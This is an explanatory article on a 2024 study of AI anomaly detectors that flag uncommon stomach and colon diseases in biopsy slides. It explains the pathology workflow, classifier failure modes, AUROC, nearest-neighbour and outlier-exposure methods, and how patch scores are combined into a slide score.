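# Detecting uncommon stomach and bowel diseases in biopsies with AI that was not trained on them

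## What was reported, and what problem does it address?

In 2024, computer scientists and pathologists in Berlin and Munich reported AI detectors that flag uncommon diseases in stomach and colon biopsies (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, *AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*). The stomach and colon slides used for training showed common findings but none of those diseases. The detectors score each new biopsy by how far it departs from those common findings. The best detector gave high scores to most of the uncommon diseases, including cancers, but low scores to a few subtle changes in the colon.

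The group posted the study as a preprint in June 2024, and the journal NEJM AI published it on 18 October 2024. The first author has since presented the method in a doctoral thesis, *Towards robust generalizable machine learning models for computational pathology* (Dippel, 2025). On 30 September 2026, 2 Minute Medicine, a website that summarises medical research for clinicians, covered the study in *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* (Cheng, 2026). Cheng reports that the best model detected unfamiliar malignancies with high accuracy but missed some subtle tissue changes. Both findings come from the 2024 article, so they describe a system that is more than two years old.

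### From endoscopy to diagnosis

To take a biopsy of the stomach or colon, a doctor performs an endoscopy, passing a flexible camera into the organ and pinching off pieces of the lining a few millimetres across. The pieces come from places that look suspicious and often from places that look normal. The laboratory then follows a fixed series of steps, which *Cross-Domain Generalization of Deep Learning-Based Image Analysis Algorithms in Histopathology* lists as fixation, dehydration, embedding in paraffin and sectioning. Fixation stops the tissue from decaying. Dehydration removes the water so that paraffin wax can take its place. Once the wax hardens, a microtome cuts the block with a precision blade into sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick.

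Such a section is almost transparent, so technicians stain it. The standard stain (H&E) combines haematoxylin, which turns the cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A pathologist examines the stained section under a microscope or, increasingly, as a very large digital scan on a screen. "Slide" here means both the stained section and its scan. The pathologist looks at the arrangement of the glands, the size and shape of the nuclei and the kinds of inflammatory cell present, and orders further stains if the H&E slide is not enough for a diagnosis. According to *PatchLens* (2026), a Duke University thesis, this examination is the gold standard for diagnosing gastrointestinal disease and is mentally demanding, because the abnormal area may be small and faint in an image with billions of pixels.

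Pathologists are in short supply in many countries. In Britain, *The pathology workforce*, from the Royal College of Pathologists (RCPath), reports that vacancies are at 10–12% and rising, and that requests for tissue examinations have grown by about 4.5% a year since 2007, fast enough to double the workload in roughly sixteen years. RCPath's 2025 *Workforce census*, which had more than 2,900 responses, found that 47% of pathologists were 50 or older. *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system*, a 2026 study of stomach biopsies, describes an urgent shortage in Japan too. It also reports that only about 10–50% of stomach biopsy samples in several Japanese hospitals contain a malignancy, so pathologists spend much of their reading time on tissue without cancer.

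Dippel and colleagues cite studies in which pathologists made significant diagnostic errors in 0.1% to 10% of cases, depending on the method and the choice of cases. Diagnoses are usually judged against another pathologist's opinion, which is more reliable for some diagnoses than for others. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of breast biopsies in which pathologists agreed with the reference diagnosis in more than 90% of invasive cancers, but in only about half of the cases of atypia, meaning abnormal cells that fall short of cancer.

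Pathologists sometimes miss disease in stomach biopsies. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, a 2026 evaluation in the Welsh health service, includes a stomach cancer that the original report had classed as a benign ulcer. Willis, Emerson and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over 1,935 stomach biopsies and found overlooked cases of intestinal metaplasia, a change in the lining that raises the risk of stomach cancer (*Machine Learning-Based Detection of Intestinal Metaplasia Identifies Clinically Missed Cases*). In Korea, Ko, Choi and colleagues (2022) built a daily AI check on finished reports because they were concerned that understaffed laboratories make more mistakes (*Improving quality control in the routine practice for histopathological interpretation*).

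### The long tail of diagnoses

If AI could take over part of this reading, the diagnoses that come up every day would be the natural place to start. The main dataset of Dippel and colleagues has 2,173 slides from the Charité, Berlin's university hospital (the Charité cohort). Ten *frequent findings* account for 1,973 of those slides, or about 90%. Six are stomach findings: normal tissue and five kinds of gastritis (irritation or inflammation of the stomach lining). The other four are colon findings: normal tissue, low-grade adenomas (benign growths that can slowly turn into cancer), hyperplastic polyps (growths that are nearly always harmless) and sessile serrated lesions (flat growths with some potential for cancer).

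The remaining 200 slides cover a wide range of other stomach and colon diseases. The article reports 56 diseases, but its appendix lists 55, with 33 for the stomach and 22 for the colon. A few, such as ulcers and leiomyomas (benign muscle tumours), appear under both organs. The diseases include carcinomas, lymphomas, metastases from breast, lung and skin, worm infections, and one case of colitis caused by the drug sevelamer. In the appendix, 23 of the 55 have only one slide each.

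A bar chart of the diagnoses in order of frequency has a few tall bars followed by many short ones, which statisticians call a long tail. The Charité data give only a rough idea of what share of diagnoses are in the tail. To include more uncommon cases, the researchers took 74 of the 200 uncommon slides from archives going back to 2000, whereas the common slides came from routine work in 2020 and 2021. Uncommon diagnoses may therefore make up somewhat less than 10% of the total in a normal week.

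The duodenum, the first stretch of the small intestine, shows the same pattern. *Duodenal Biopsy Audit*, a 2025 review of 18 months of reports from a large referral centre, covered 6,245 duodenal biopsies. Almost 74% were normal, nearly 9% fell within the spectrum of coeliac disease, and about 6% showed non-specific inflammation. Cancers and precancerous flat changes together made up 0.64%, or about 40 biopsies. Lymphomas made up 0.10%, or about six biopsies, which is far too few to train a classifier and still have cases left to test it.

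Frederick Klauschen, a senior author and the director of the Institute of Pathology at LMU Munich, compares current diagnostic AI to a family doctor who "only had to diagnose coughs, runny noses, and sore throats". In the university's press release, *AI in medicine* (2024), he says that the actual challenge is to detect the less common diseases as well.

### Infrequent and rare diseases

Infrequent diagnoses are those that pathologists seldom see in biopsies. They only partly overlap with rare diseases, which are usually defined by a prevalence below 1 in 2,000 people, the threshold that *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) gives. Of the 100 infrequent colon slides in the Charité cohort, 23 show colorectal cancer, 15 ulcerative colitis and 8 Crohn's disease, none of which is a rare disease. Gastric adenocarcinoma is among the most numerous infrequent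 diagnoses in the stomach, although gastric cancer is the fifth most commonly diagnosed cancer in the world.

Some of the diseases are rare by any measure, such as hepatoid adenocarcinoma of the stomach, a cancer whose cells resemble liver cells. The cohort has one slide of it.

A large hospital has plenty of colorectal cancer slides, so developers can train an ordinary classifier on them. If a detector finds colorectal cancer without such training, that is good evidence that the method works, but weak evidence that it fills a gap left by other AI. For diseases with too few slides to train a classifier, the evidence is often only one or two slides per disease.

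### Why a classifier fails on diseases outside its list

Most diagnostic AI uses supervised learning, in which experts label many example images and a neural network learns to reproduce the labels. The resulting classifier has a fixed list of answers. For each image, it computes a score for every answer and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. With two possible answers, A and B, and scores a and b, the probability of A is usually calculated as e^a / (e^a + e^b).

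This formula depends only on the difference between the scores. An image that strongly resembles both diseases, with scores of 8 for A and 5 for B, gets a probability of about 95% for A. An image that resembles neither, with scores of −5 and −8, gets the same probability. The conversion discards how high or low the scores were, which would have shown that the second image fits neither disease, and it doesn't allow "none of these" as an answer.

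A study of lung cancer shows how often this happens, even with a safeguard. In *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 941 slides to distinguish the two most common types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. To estimate its uncertainty, they had the network process every small piece of a slide 30 times, each time with a random selection of its internal units switched off, and measured how much the 30 answers varied. If the variation for a slide was too large, the system marked its answer as low-confidence.

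Accuracy on lung cancers from an outside collection was 85.3% without the safeguard and 97.5% among the patients for whom the system was confident. Dolezal and colleagues then ran the system on 4,015 slides of tumours from other organs that were neither adenocarcinomas nor squamous cell carcinomas, so none of its possible answers could be correct. It marked 3,153 slides (78.5%) as low-confidence but confidently mislabelled the other 862 (21.5%), 412 as squamous cell carcinoma and 450 as adenocarcinoma.

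A likely reason is that this kind of test mainly detects uncertainty between the two known answers. It is good at picking out a lung tumour with features of both types. But a tumour that belongs to neither type can still fall far from the dividing line, where the 30 answers agree.

Newer networks still have this problem. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for the same two lung cancers on top of a foundation model, a large model pretrained on many unlabelled images. Such a model produces numerical descriptions of tissue that can be reused for other tasks. One of their baselines counted a slide as familiar if the classifier's highest probability was above a cut-off, which they set so that 95% of the lung slides passed. Between 79% and 85% of the slides of pancreatic, brain, colon and breast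 cancer also passed. These percentages cannot be compared with the 21.5% above, because the cut-off follows a different and more lenient rule, but they show that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether a disease is one it was trained to recognise.

Any slide might show an uncommon disease, so a pathologist has to confirm every result from a classifier trained only on common ones. The classifier therefore saves less work than its accuracy suggests. Dippel and colleagues argue in the appendix to their article against solving this by adding an "other" category trained on whatever uncommon cases a hospital can find. A detector trained on only some kinds of abnormality tends to become biased towards those kinds and to generalise badly to the rest.

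### Anomaly detection and how to measure it

In anomaly detection, a model learns what common data look like, as precisely as possible, and flags whatever deviates. It does this without labelled examples of the deviations. In this study, an *anomaly* is any finding outside the ten frequent ones. The definition depends on the organ, so a hyperplastic polyp is a frequent finding in the colon but an anomaly in the stomach.

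An anomaly is not the same as a disease. Bacterial gastritis, for example, needs treatment, but the detector should not flag it because it is one of the frequent findings. The detector gives each slide an *anomaly score*, which is higher the less the slide resembles the frequent findings, but it does not name what it has found. The model scores small squares of the slide, called *patches*, and combines the highest patch scores into a score for the whole slide.

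A laboratory has to choose a threshold to turn scores into decisions. The detector flags every slide that scores at or above the threshold and clears the rest, which are called *cleared slides*. *Sensitivity* is the percentage of anomalous slides that the detector flags, and *specificity* is the percentage of common slides that it clears.

Suppose three anomalous slides score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four common slides score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.65, the detector flags two of the three anomalies and clears all four common slides, so sensitivity is 67% and specificity is 100%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.35, the same detector flags all three anomalies but also the common slide that scored 0.6, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity drops to 75%.

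To measure performance without depending on a threshold, researchers usually use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of common slides wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous slide scores higher than a randomly chosen common one. The example has three anomalous slides and four common ones, which makes 12 pairs. The anomalous slides that scored 0.9 and 0.7 scored higher than all four common slides, and the one that scored 0.4 scored higher than three of them. The anomalous slide therefore scored higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is about 92%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

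Dippel and colleagues' best detector reached an AUROC of 95.0% for the stomach and 91.0% for the colon. Averages like these can hide a disease that the detector misses. For example, if 19 of 20 anomalous slides score above every common slide, and the last, the only example of its disease, scores below every common slide, the AUROC is exactly 95%. The detector would miss that disease unless its threshold were low enough to flag every common slide as well.

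## How can a model flag a disease it has never been shown?

To score a biopsy, software first finds the tissue in the scan, cuts it into patches and standardises their colours. A model then gives each patch an anomaly score. The slide's score is the average of the highest-scoring 10% of patches, and a heatmap shows where the high scores are. In *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, Dippel and colleagues compare three scoring methods, which measure a patch's similarity to common tissue in different ways.

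### Preparing the patches

Much of a scanned slide is empty glass, so the software draws a boundary around the tissue. It cuts the area inside into square patches at 20x magnification, where each pixel covers about half a micrometre. A cell nucleus is roughly 10 to 20 pixels wide at this scale, enough to show its shape and texture. The software discards patches that are more than 80% background.

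Networks of this kind cannot process an image with billions of pixels at once, so they work on small patches of each slide. Cutting up the slides also produces a lot of training data. The study's 5,423 slides yielded 17 million patches, or about 3,100 per slide. Every patch from a slide with a frequent finding counts as common, so pathologists did not have to mark anything on the training slides. They drew detailed outlines only on the anomalous slides, to test whether the high scores fell in the right places.

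The drawback is that the model scores each patch without its surroundings. For example, inflammation can distort the layout of the glands in the colon, but Dippel and colleagues note that even pathologists can hardly recognise such changes on a single patch.

The colours of a slide vary with the dyes, the thickness of the section and the scanner. The software evens them out with Reinhard's method, which shifts and stretches a patch's colour values until their average and spread match a target. The target is the average of the frequent findings. This should keep a paler stain from raising the anomaly score by itself, which matters most when slides come from another hospital.

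The software then makes ten versions of each patch, with slightly different crops and colours, and averages their scores. This made little difference on the Berlin slides, raising the slide AUROC from 91.1% to 91.5% for the colon and lowering it from 94.7% to 94.4% for the stomach.

### Why rebuilding the image works poorly

Most earlier work on anomaly detection in tissue relied on reconstruction, often using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Developers train it only on images of common tissue, so it should rebuild common tissue well and a tumour badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

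Dippel and colleagues tested this by training an autoencoder that compresses each patch into 512 numbers. On whole slides, its AUROC was 63.73% for the stomach and 65.58% for the colon. On individual stomach patches, it was 51.33%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

They attribute the failure to the variety of common tissue. Good screws from a factory look much alike, so a scratch stands out. Common biopsies contain glands cut at different angles, muscle, mucus and several kinds of inflammation. An autoencoder flexible enough to reconstruct all of these can probably reconstruct many tumours too, since tumours also consist of nuclei, fibres and gaps.

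Shortening the compressed list does not solve the problem. Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images* that strong compression blurs the rebuilt image and can hide small lesions, while weak compression lets the network rebuild abnormal tissue as well. They add that pixel-by-pixel errors are very sensitive to edges and background. A normal patch with many sharp edges could therefore get a higher score than an even sheet of tumour cells.

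An autoencoder can fail to flag even data far from anything in its training set. Suppose, for example, that every normal data point has two equal coordinates, such as (1, 1) or (3, 3). An autoencoder can store such a point as a single number and rebuild it perfectly. It can do the same with (1000, 1000), although that point is far from all the training data. It rebuilds the much closer point (3, 3.2) as (3.1, 3.1), so that point gets a higher anomaly score than (1000, 1000).

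Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that linear autoencoders always have such blind spots at any distance from the training data. For nonlinear autoencoders, which developers use for images, they construct an example with the same fault and report similar failures in experiments.

The biopsy study used a simple autoencoder. Dippel and colleagues acknowledge that additional training objectives might have improved it, though they expected only a small gain. Their results are therefore strong evidence against plain pixel reconstruction on these slides, but weaker evidence against more elaborate versions.

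### Measuring the distance to common tissue

Two patches of normal stomach lining can differ in almost every pixel. To recognise them as similar, a detector needs a description of the tissue that does not depend on these differences. One of the three detectors gets its descriptions from CTransPath, a publicly available pretrained model that converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers used as coordinates. If the model works well, patches with similar tissue have vectors close together.

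Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer-based unsupervised contrastive learning for histopathological image classification*, trained CTransPath without diagnostic labels on about 15 million patches from more than 30,000 slides. The software made two altered copies of each patch by cropping, blurring and changing the colours. Training made the network's vectors for the two copies more similar and its vectors for different patches less similar. The network therefore has to rely on features that survive the alterations, such as tissue structure.

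This method, called contrastive learning, has a weakness in pathology. Two patches from different slides may show the same kind of tissue, yet training would push them apart. Wang and colleagues therefore had the software search a store of earlier patches for the four with the most similar vectors, and treated those as matches too. For a patch with vector z, matches z⁺ and non-matches z⁻, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

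loss = −ln [ Σ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( Σ exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ) ]

Here z·z⁺ measures how similar the two vectors are, and τ is a constant set to 0.2. The loss is close to zero when the patch is much more similar to its matches than to everything else.

To test the vectors, Wang and colleagues took 8,699 patches of normal colon tissue and three types of colorectal polyp, and found the other patch with the nearest vector to each. The two patches were of the same type in 63% of cases, compared with 57% when the vectors came from a similar network pretrained on everyday photographs. The vectors contain information about the diagnosis, but patches with similar vectors often have different diagnoses.

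For anomaly detection, the software stores the vectors of common patches from the training slides. It then finds the k stored vectors nearest to the vector of a new patch, where k is a fixed number. In the basic version of the method, the anomaly score is the average distance to them:

score(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖

where f(x) is the vector of the new patch and f(xᵢ) are its nearest neighbours. Dippel and colleagues used a modified version of this rule. Measuring the distance to neighbours works better than measuring it to the average of all common patches when common tissue forms several clusters. A strange patch might lie halfway between the clusters for glands and muscle, close to the overall average but far from any real common patch.

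The detector's performance depends heavily on the quality of the vectors. In a comparison of pretrained models, CTransPath reached a slide AUROC of 95.1% for the stomach and 90.4% for the colon. A network pretrained on photographs reached only 73.9% and 66.4% with the same nearest-neighbour approach.

### Fine-tuning on common tissue alone

CTransPath learned from slides of many organs, so its vectors are not specific to stomach or colon biopsies. For another detector, Dippel and colleagues fine-tuned CTransPath on the frequent findings with a one-class loss, which needs only common patches. They followed a method that Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *PANDA*, developed for photographs. Its loss is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors of the common patches and a fixed centre c:

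L = Σ ‖f(x) − c‖²

The centre is typically the average vector before fine-tuning. As training reduces the loss, the vectors of common patches move closer together. Those of anomalous patches should stay further from the centre, because the network was never trained to move them.

However, the network can reduce the loss to zero by giving every image the same vector c, including images of tumours, and it then can't tell them apart. Reiss and colleagues observed this collapse in one experiment with photographs. Normal and anomalous images both moved towards c, but relative to the normal images, the anomalous ones first moved outwards and only later collapsed inwards. Stopping training early therefore helps, as does penalising changes to the weights that mattered most in pretraining.

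Dippel and colleagues guarded against collapse by keeping the first blocks of the network fixed and limiting the size of each training step. Fine-tuning improved the ranking of individual patches but not of whole slides. CTransPath's patch AUROC rose from 87.2% to 89.6% for the stomach and from 84.3% to 86.2% for the colon. Its slide AUROC fell from 95.1% to 93.5% for the stomach and from 90.4% to 88.9% for the colon.

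These results can be consistent because the slide score uses only the highest-scoring patches. If fine-tuning raises the scores of a few unusual patches on common slides, those slides rank higher even though most patches are ordered better than before. The single centre may also work better for photographs of one kind of object than for a mixture of glands, muscle and inflamed tissue.

### Training against other organs

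A detector trained only on common tissue has no examples of anything else. Outlier exposure provides stand-ins for those missing examples by also training the detector on a separate collection of outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found that this made detectors better at detecting kinds of anomalies they were not trained on.

Dippel and colleagues applied the idea to tissue, with a separate detector for each organ. The stomach detector uses patches from the frequent stomach findings as the common data. Its stand-ins are patches of frequent colon findings and patches from the 2,901 auxiliary slides, which show organs such as the prostate, kidney, liver, lung and small intestine. The colon detector uses stomach patches as stand-ins instead.

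The network is a ResNet-18, a widely used image network with 18 layers, and it starts from random weights. For each patch x it produces a number s(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the patch is a stand-in. After training, this probability serves as the anomaly score. The training loss is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a classifier with two answers:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ ln s(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − s(xᵢ)) ]

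N is the number of patches, and the label yᵢ is 1 for a stand-in and 0 for a common patch. A liver patch adds about 0.11 to the sum if its score is 0.9 and about 2.30 if its score is 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce the sum.

Each training step uses a batch of 32 patches, with 16 common patches and 16 stand-ins. About half of the stand-ins come from similar tissue (the small intestine and either the colon or the stomach), which forces the network to learn fine distinctions. The rest come from all the other organs and add variety. The choice of stand-in tissue had a large effect on the results.

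Smooth muscle and connective tissue look much the same in the stomach as in many other organs, so the network would receive nearly identical patches with opposite labels. To prevent this, the software removes stand-ins that are too similar to common patches. It measures this with cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors.

Training each detector took less than a day on one graphics processor, whereas pretraining CTransPath had taken about 250 hours on 48 older processors. Dippel and colleagues also fine-tuned CTransPath with outlier exposure, and it performed about as well as the ResNet-18, so outlier exposure does not need a pretrained model.

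In the main evaluation, outlier exposure reached a slide AUROC of 95.04% for the stomach, a negligible gain over the best result without it (94.95%). The gain for the colon was small, at 91.01% against 89.76%. Outlier exposure had a clearer advantage in locating abnormal tissue, with a patch AUROC of 91.37% against 89.73% for the stomach and 90.47% against 87.03% for the colon.

### What the ideal classifier learns

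It is not obvious why a network that can tell stomach from liver should also recognise a stomach tumour. The loss function gives part of the answer. Let n(x) be the density of common patches at x, meaning roughly how often patches like x occur in the common data, and let q(x) be the density of auxiliary patches. With balanced batches, half of the patches come from each set. If the network gives patches like x the score s, their expected contribution to the loss is

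−½ [ q(x) ln s + n(x) ln(1 − s) ]

The best score makes this as small as possible. At the minimum the derivative with respect to s is zero, which gives

q(x)/s = n(x)/(1 − s)

Solving for s gives the ideal score:

s(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + n(x))

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the corresponding formula for any mixture of the two sets. Some invented densities show what it implies for a stomach detector:

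| Kind of patch | Common density n | Auxiliary density q | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal stomach gland | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Smooth muscle, with similar stand-ins left in | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Smooth muscle, with similar stand-ins removed | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Liver | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Tumour unlike anything in either set | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The ideal classifier separates common tissue from auxiliary tissue as well as their overlap allows. Removing near-duplicates matters because, as the muscle rows show, leaving them in gives ordinary muscle a score of 0.5, and a harmless biopsy with plenty of muscle can then look suspicious.

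The ratio of common patches to stand-ins affects the size of the scores. With four common patches for every stand-in, the ideal score becomes q/(q + 4n), so muscle for which q and n are equal would score 0.2 instead of 0.5. The patches stay in the same order because the score still rises with the ratio of q to n, but the slides could change order because their scores are averages of patch scores.

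For the tumour in the last row, the formula gives 0/0. No patch like it occurs in training, so the loss is the same whether the classifier gives it a score of 0 or 1. The formula therefore does not determine the score for tissue that is unlike both sets.

How a network responds to images unlike its training data depends on how it extends the patterns it has learned. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) study networks built from ReLUs, simple units that replace negative values with zero, such as ResNet-18. They prove that multiplying all the values of almost any input by a large enough number pushes the network's confidence in one of its answers, which could be "common", towards 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, but it shows that a ReLU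 network does not automatically become uncertain when the input is unlike its training data.

Outlier exposure should plausibly do better than that on tumours. To separate the stomach from something as similar as the small intestine, the network has to learn features specific to common stomach tissue, such as the shape of its glands. A tumour that destroys the glands also destroys those features, so the network should place the patch on the auxiliary side. The argument is weaker for a disease that leaves the tissue looking almost normal. A patch with such a disease lies where n is high, so its score will be low however serious the disease is.

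BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose co-director Klaus-Robert Müller helped lead the study, describes the trained model as enclosing the common findings within a "compact decision boundary", with anomalies outside. An ordinary two-answer classifier does not guarantee such a boundary. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) explain in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* that the classifier's last layer divides the vectors with a flat plane, and the region on the common side can extend indefinitely. They designed an alternative, hypersphere classification, which counts a patch as common only if its vector z lies near the origin. The probability that the patch is common is exp(−‖z‖²), which falls towards zero as z moves away from the origin in any direction.

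Despite its safer geometry, the hypersphere version performed about as well as the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Liznerski and colleagues measured an AUROC of 95.9% for the hypersphere version and 96.1% for the ordinary classifier. The hypersphere version did better when there were only a handful of stand-ins or when they were not very informative. On photographs of manufacturing defects, with unrelated photographs as stand-ins, it reached about 70%, against 66% for the ordinary classifier. A specialised method reached about 99%, so neither version was competitive on subtle defects.

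In the biopsy study, the hypersphere version scored 1.0 percentage point lower than the ordinary classifier on stomach slides and almost exactly the same on colon slides. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether outlier exposure generalizes beyond the auxiliary tissue used in training, and the answer can differ between diseases.

### From patch scores to a slide score

Dippel and colleagues score each slide by averaging its highest-scoring 10% of patches. This average can be too low to flag a small lesion, even if the network scores every patch of the lesion correctly.

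Take an invented slide with 2,000 patches, of which 20 show a tumour and score 0.95. The other 1,980 score 0.2. The highest-scoring 10% are 200 patches: all 20 tumour patches and 180 ordinary ones. Their average is

(20 × 0.95 + 180 × 0.2) / 200 = 0.275

The tumour raised the slide score only from 0.2 to 0.275. Averaging the top 20 patches (1%) would have given a score of 0.95.

The tumour covers 1% of the tissue, so it makes up only a tenth of the patches in the average and raises the slide score by only a tenth of the difference between 0.2 and 0.95, to 0.275. A tumour covering 4% would give a score of 0.5, and one covering 10% or more would give 0.95. Extra healthy tissue on the slide can also lower the score when the tumour is unchanged. If the same 20 tumour patches were on a slide with 500 patches, they would make up 4% of it, and the score would be 0.5 instead of 0.275.

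Common slides can also score above 0.2. Suppose a harmless slide has 2,000 patches, of which 100 contain slightly unusual tissue and score 0.4, while the rest score 0.2. The highest-scoring 10% of its patches average 0.3, so it ranks above the slide with the tumour. A threshold low enough to flag the tumour would also flag the harmless slide.

Averaging over fewer patches would reduce the dilution, but it would make the slide score more sensitive to isolated errors, especially from blurred areas and pen marks. In the biopsy study, the patch AUROC for such artefacts was 80.9% for the colon and 75.6% for the stomach, lower than for real anomalies but well above the 50% expected by chance. If the slide score averaged only the top 1% of patches, 20 blurred patches with high scores could be enough to flag a harmless slide with 2,000 patches.

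Cui and colleagues point out that other systems use the average or the maximum of all patch scores, and the choice can affect the results. In their additional experiments, Dippel and colleagues varied the training data, the image alterations, the network and the loss but kept the 10% fixed, so their results do not show how many small lesions a different percentage would have caught or how many false alarms it would have caused.

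The 10% rule works better for changes that are weak but widespread. A leiomyoma, a benign muscle tumour, can look just like normal smooth muscle on a single patch. In the Berlin slides, muscle from deep biopsies tended to score slightly higher than the lining of the organ. Because a leiomyoma fills many patches with muscle, the detector can give the slide a high score without detecting anything abnormal in the individual patches. Dippel and colleagues report that leiomyoma slides had noticeably raised scores. A harmless biopsy that contains a lot of muscle could also get a raised score.

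The heatmap keeps the local information that the slide score loses. To draw it, the software cuts the patches so that neighbouring ones overlap by 75 pixels, averages the scores where they overlap and converts the averages into colours. In the invented example, the 20 tumour patches would stand out to a pathologist who opened the heatmap, but nobody might open it if the laboratory relied on the slide score of 0.275 to clear the slide.

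## What had the model already seen, and which training choices mattered?

LMU's press release says the model flags deviations "without having to be specifically trained for these rarer cases". That is accurate, since the training data contained no anomalous stomach or colon slides, but the networks may still have been trained on similar diseases. The outlier exposure detector was trained on diseased tissue from other organs, and the nearest-neighbour detector relies on CTransPath, whose pretraining slides included stomach and colon cancers.

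### Diseased tissue among the auxiliary slides

The 2,901 auxiliary slides include both healthy and diseased tissue. Of these, 599 are of the prostate, 459 of the kidney, 402 of the liver, 401 of the lung, 283 of the small intestine and 204 of the breast. The remaining 553 come from other organs or show a mixture. The appendix to *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* lists these slides by organ but not by diagnosis, so it doesn't show how many contain cancer. Many probably do, since doctors usually take prostate and breast tissue because they suspect cancer.

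During training, every auxiliary patch has the same label, whether it shows healthy liver or a lung tumour, so the network never learns to label tissue as cancer. But it may learn to give high scores to the large, irregular nuclei found in lung tumours and many other cancers. A stomach cancer could then score high partly because it resembles other cancers, not only because it differs from common stomach tissue.

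The overlap is probably closest for metastases. The anomalous stomach slides include five with breast cancer metastases and one with a lung cancer metastasis. If the auxiliary slides show the same cancers, the network has already learned to give high scores to nearly the same cells, although never inside the stomach lining. Crohn's disease is another possible overlap, because it affects the small intestine as well as the colon. The auxiliary slides are much less likely to include anything similar to colitis caused by sevelamer, so the claim that the model was not trained on the disease is stronger for this colitis than for metastases or Crohn's disease.

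### Stomach and colon cancers in CTransPath's pretraining

Wang and colleagues pretrained CTransPath on two public slide collections. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American research project, supplied 29,763 slides covering more than 25 parts of the body and more than 32 cancer subtypes. Another 2,457 slides came from PAIP, a Korean collection.

Both collections contain cancers that the biopsy study counts as anomalies. The National Cancer Institute's *The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) Cancers Selected for Study* lists 443 cases of gastric adenocarcinoma and 633 of colorectal adenocarcinoma. PAIP has 900 slides of colorectal cancer, more than for any other organ. Wang and colleagues kept every organ. They removed 309 TCGA slides only because the files did not record the magnification, and the instructions published with their code are to download every slide in both collections.

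CTransPath learned without diagnostic labels, but training on thousands of tumour patches could still have helped it give tumours vectors unlike those of normal glands. The nearest-neighbour detector depends on that difference. The advantage should be smaller for inflammatory diseases, which appear in 52 of the 100 anomalous colon slides, because TCGA selected tumour samples.

To test a network without this exposure, Dippel and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 with contrastive learning on the frequent findings alone. With the nearest-neighbour method, its slide AUROC was 80.79% for the colon and 91.54% for the stomach, compared with 90.39% and 95.09% for CTransPath. Although its training images included no anomalous diseases of any organ, the ResNet-18 usually ranked anomalous slides above common ones. CTransPath's lead may come from the cancers in its pretraining, but it also had a different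 design and was pretrained on a far larger and more varied set of images.

Pretraining on many cancer types did not by itself produce a good detector. HIPT, a network pretrained on 104 million images from 33 cancer types, reached 85.84% for the colon and 87.31% for the stomach. A network pretrained only on breast cancer slides scored nearly as high, with 84.57% and 86.63%.

The best detector, the ResNet-18 with outlier exposure, had none of this pretraining. Replacing the ResNet-18 with CTransPath did not clearly improve the results, so earlier training on stomach and colon cancers gave no clear advantage when combined with outlier exposure.

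### Why the training data left out low-grade adenomas

Colon tissue can change gradually from normal lining to low-grade adenoma, high-grade adenoma and then cancer, and patches from different stages can look very similar. If the network learned to give low scores to low-grade adenomas, it might also give low scores to high-grade adenomas and cancers, which most need attention.

Dippel and colleagues therefore left low-grade adenomas out of the common training data, although these make up 321 of the 1,012 frequent colon slides. In testing, low-grade adenomas still counted as frequent findings, so flagging one was a false alarm.

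The low-grade adenomas got low scores even though they were absent from the common training data. Dippel and colleagues attribute this to the adenomas' similarity to the deep parts of the crypts, the tube-shaped glands of the normal colon lining. The low scores were useful here, but a dangerous disease that looked like normal crypts on a single patch could go unflagged for the same reason.

The decision also shows that the researchers used their knowledge of the anomalies to design the training data, even though they did not train on slides of them. They knew that high-grade adenomas and cancers were the important cases and chose the common data to keep those separate. None of their ablation experiments, which change one part of the system at a time, compares detectors trained with and without low-grade adenomas, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

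### Changing the stand-ins

Dippel and colleagues trained detectors with eight sets of auxiliary data to find out how much these data matter. They used a single split of the slides into training and test data for all these experiments, whereas the main results come from five-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the data into five parts, training five models that each leave out a different part, and averaging the results.

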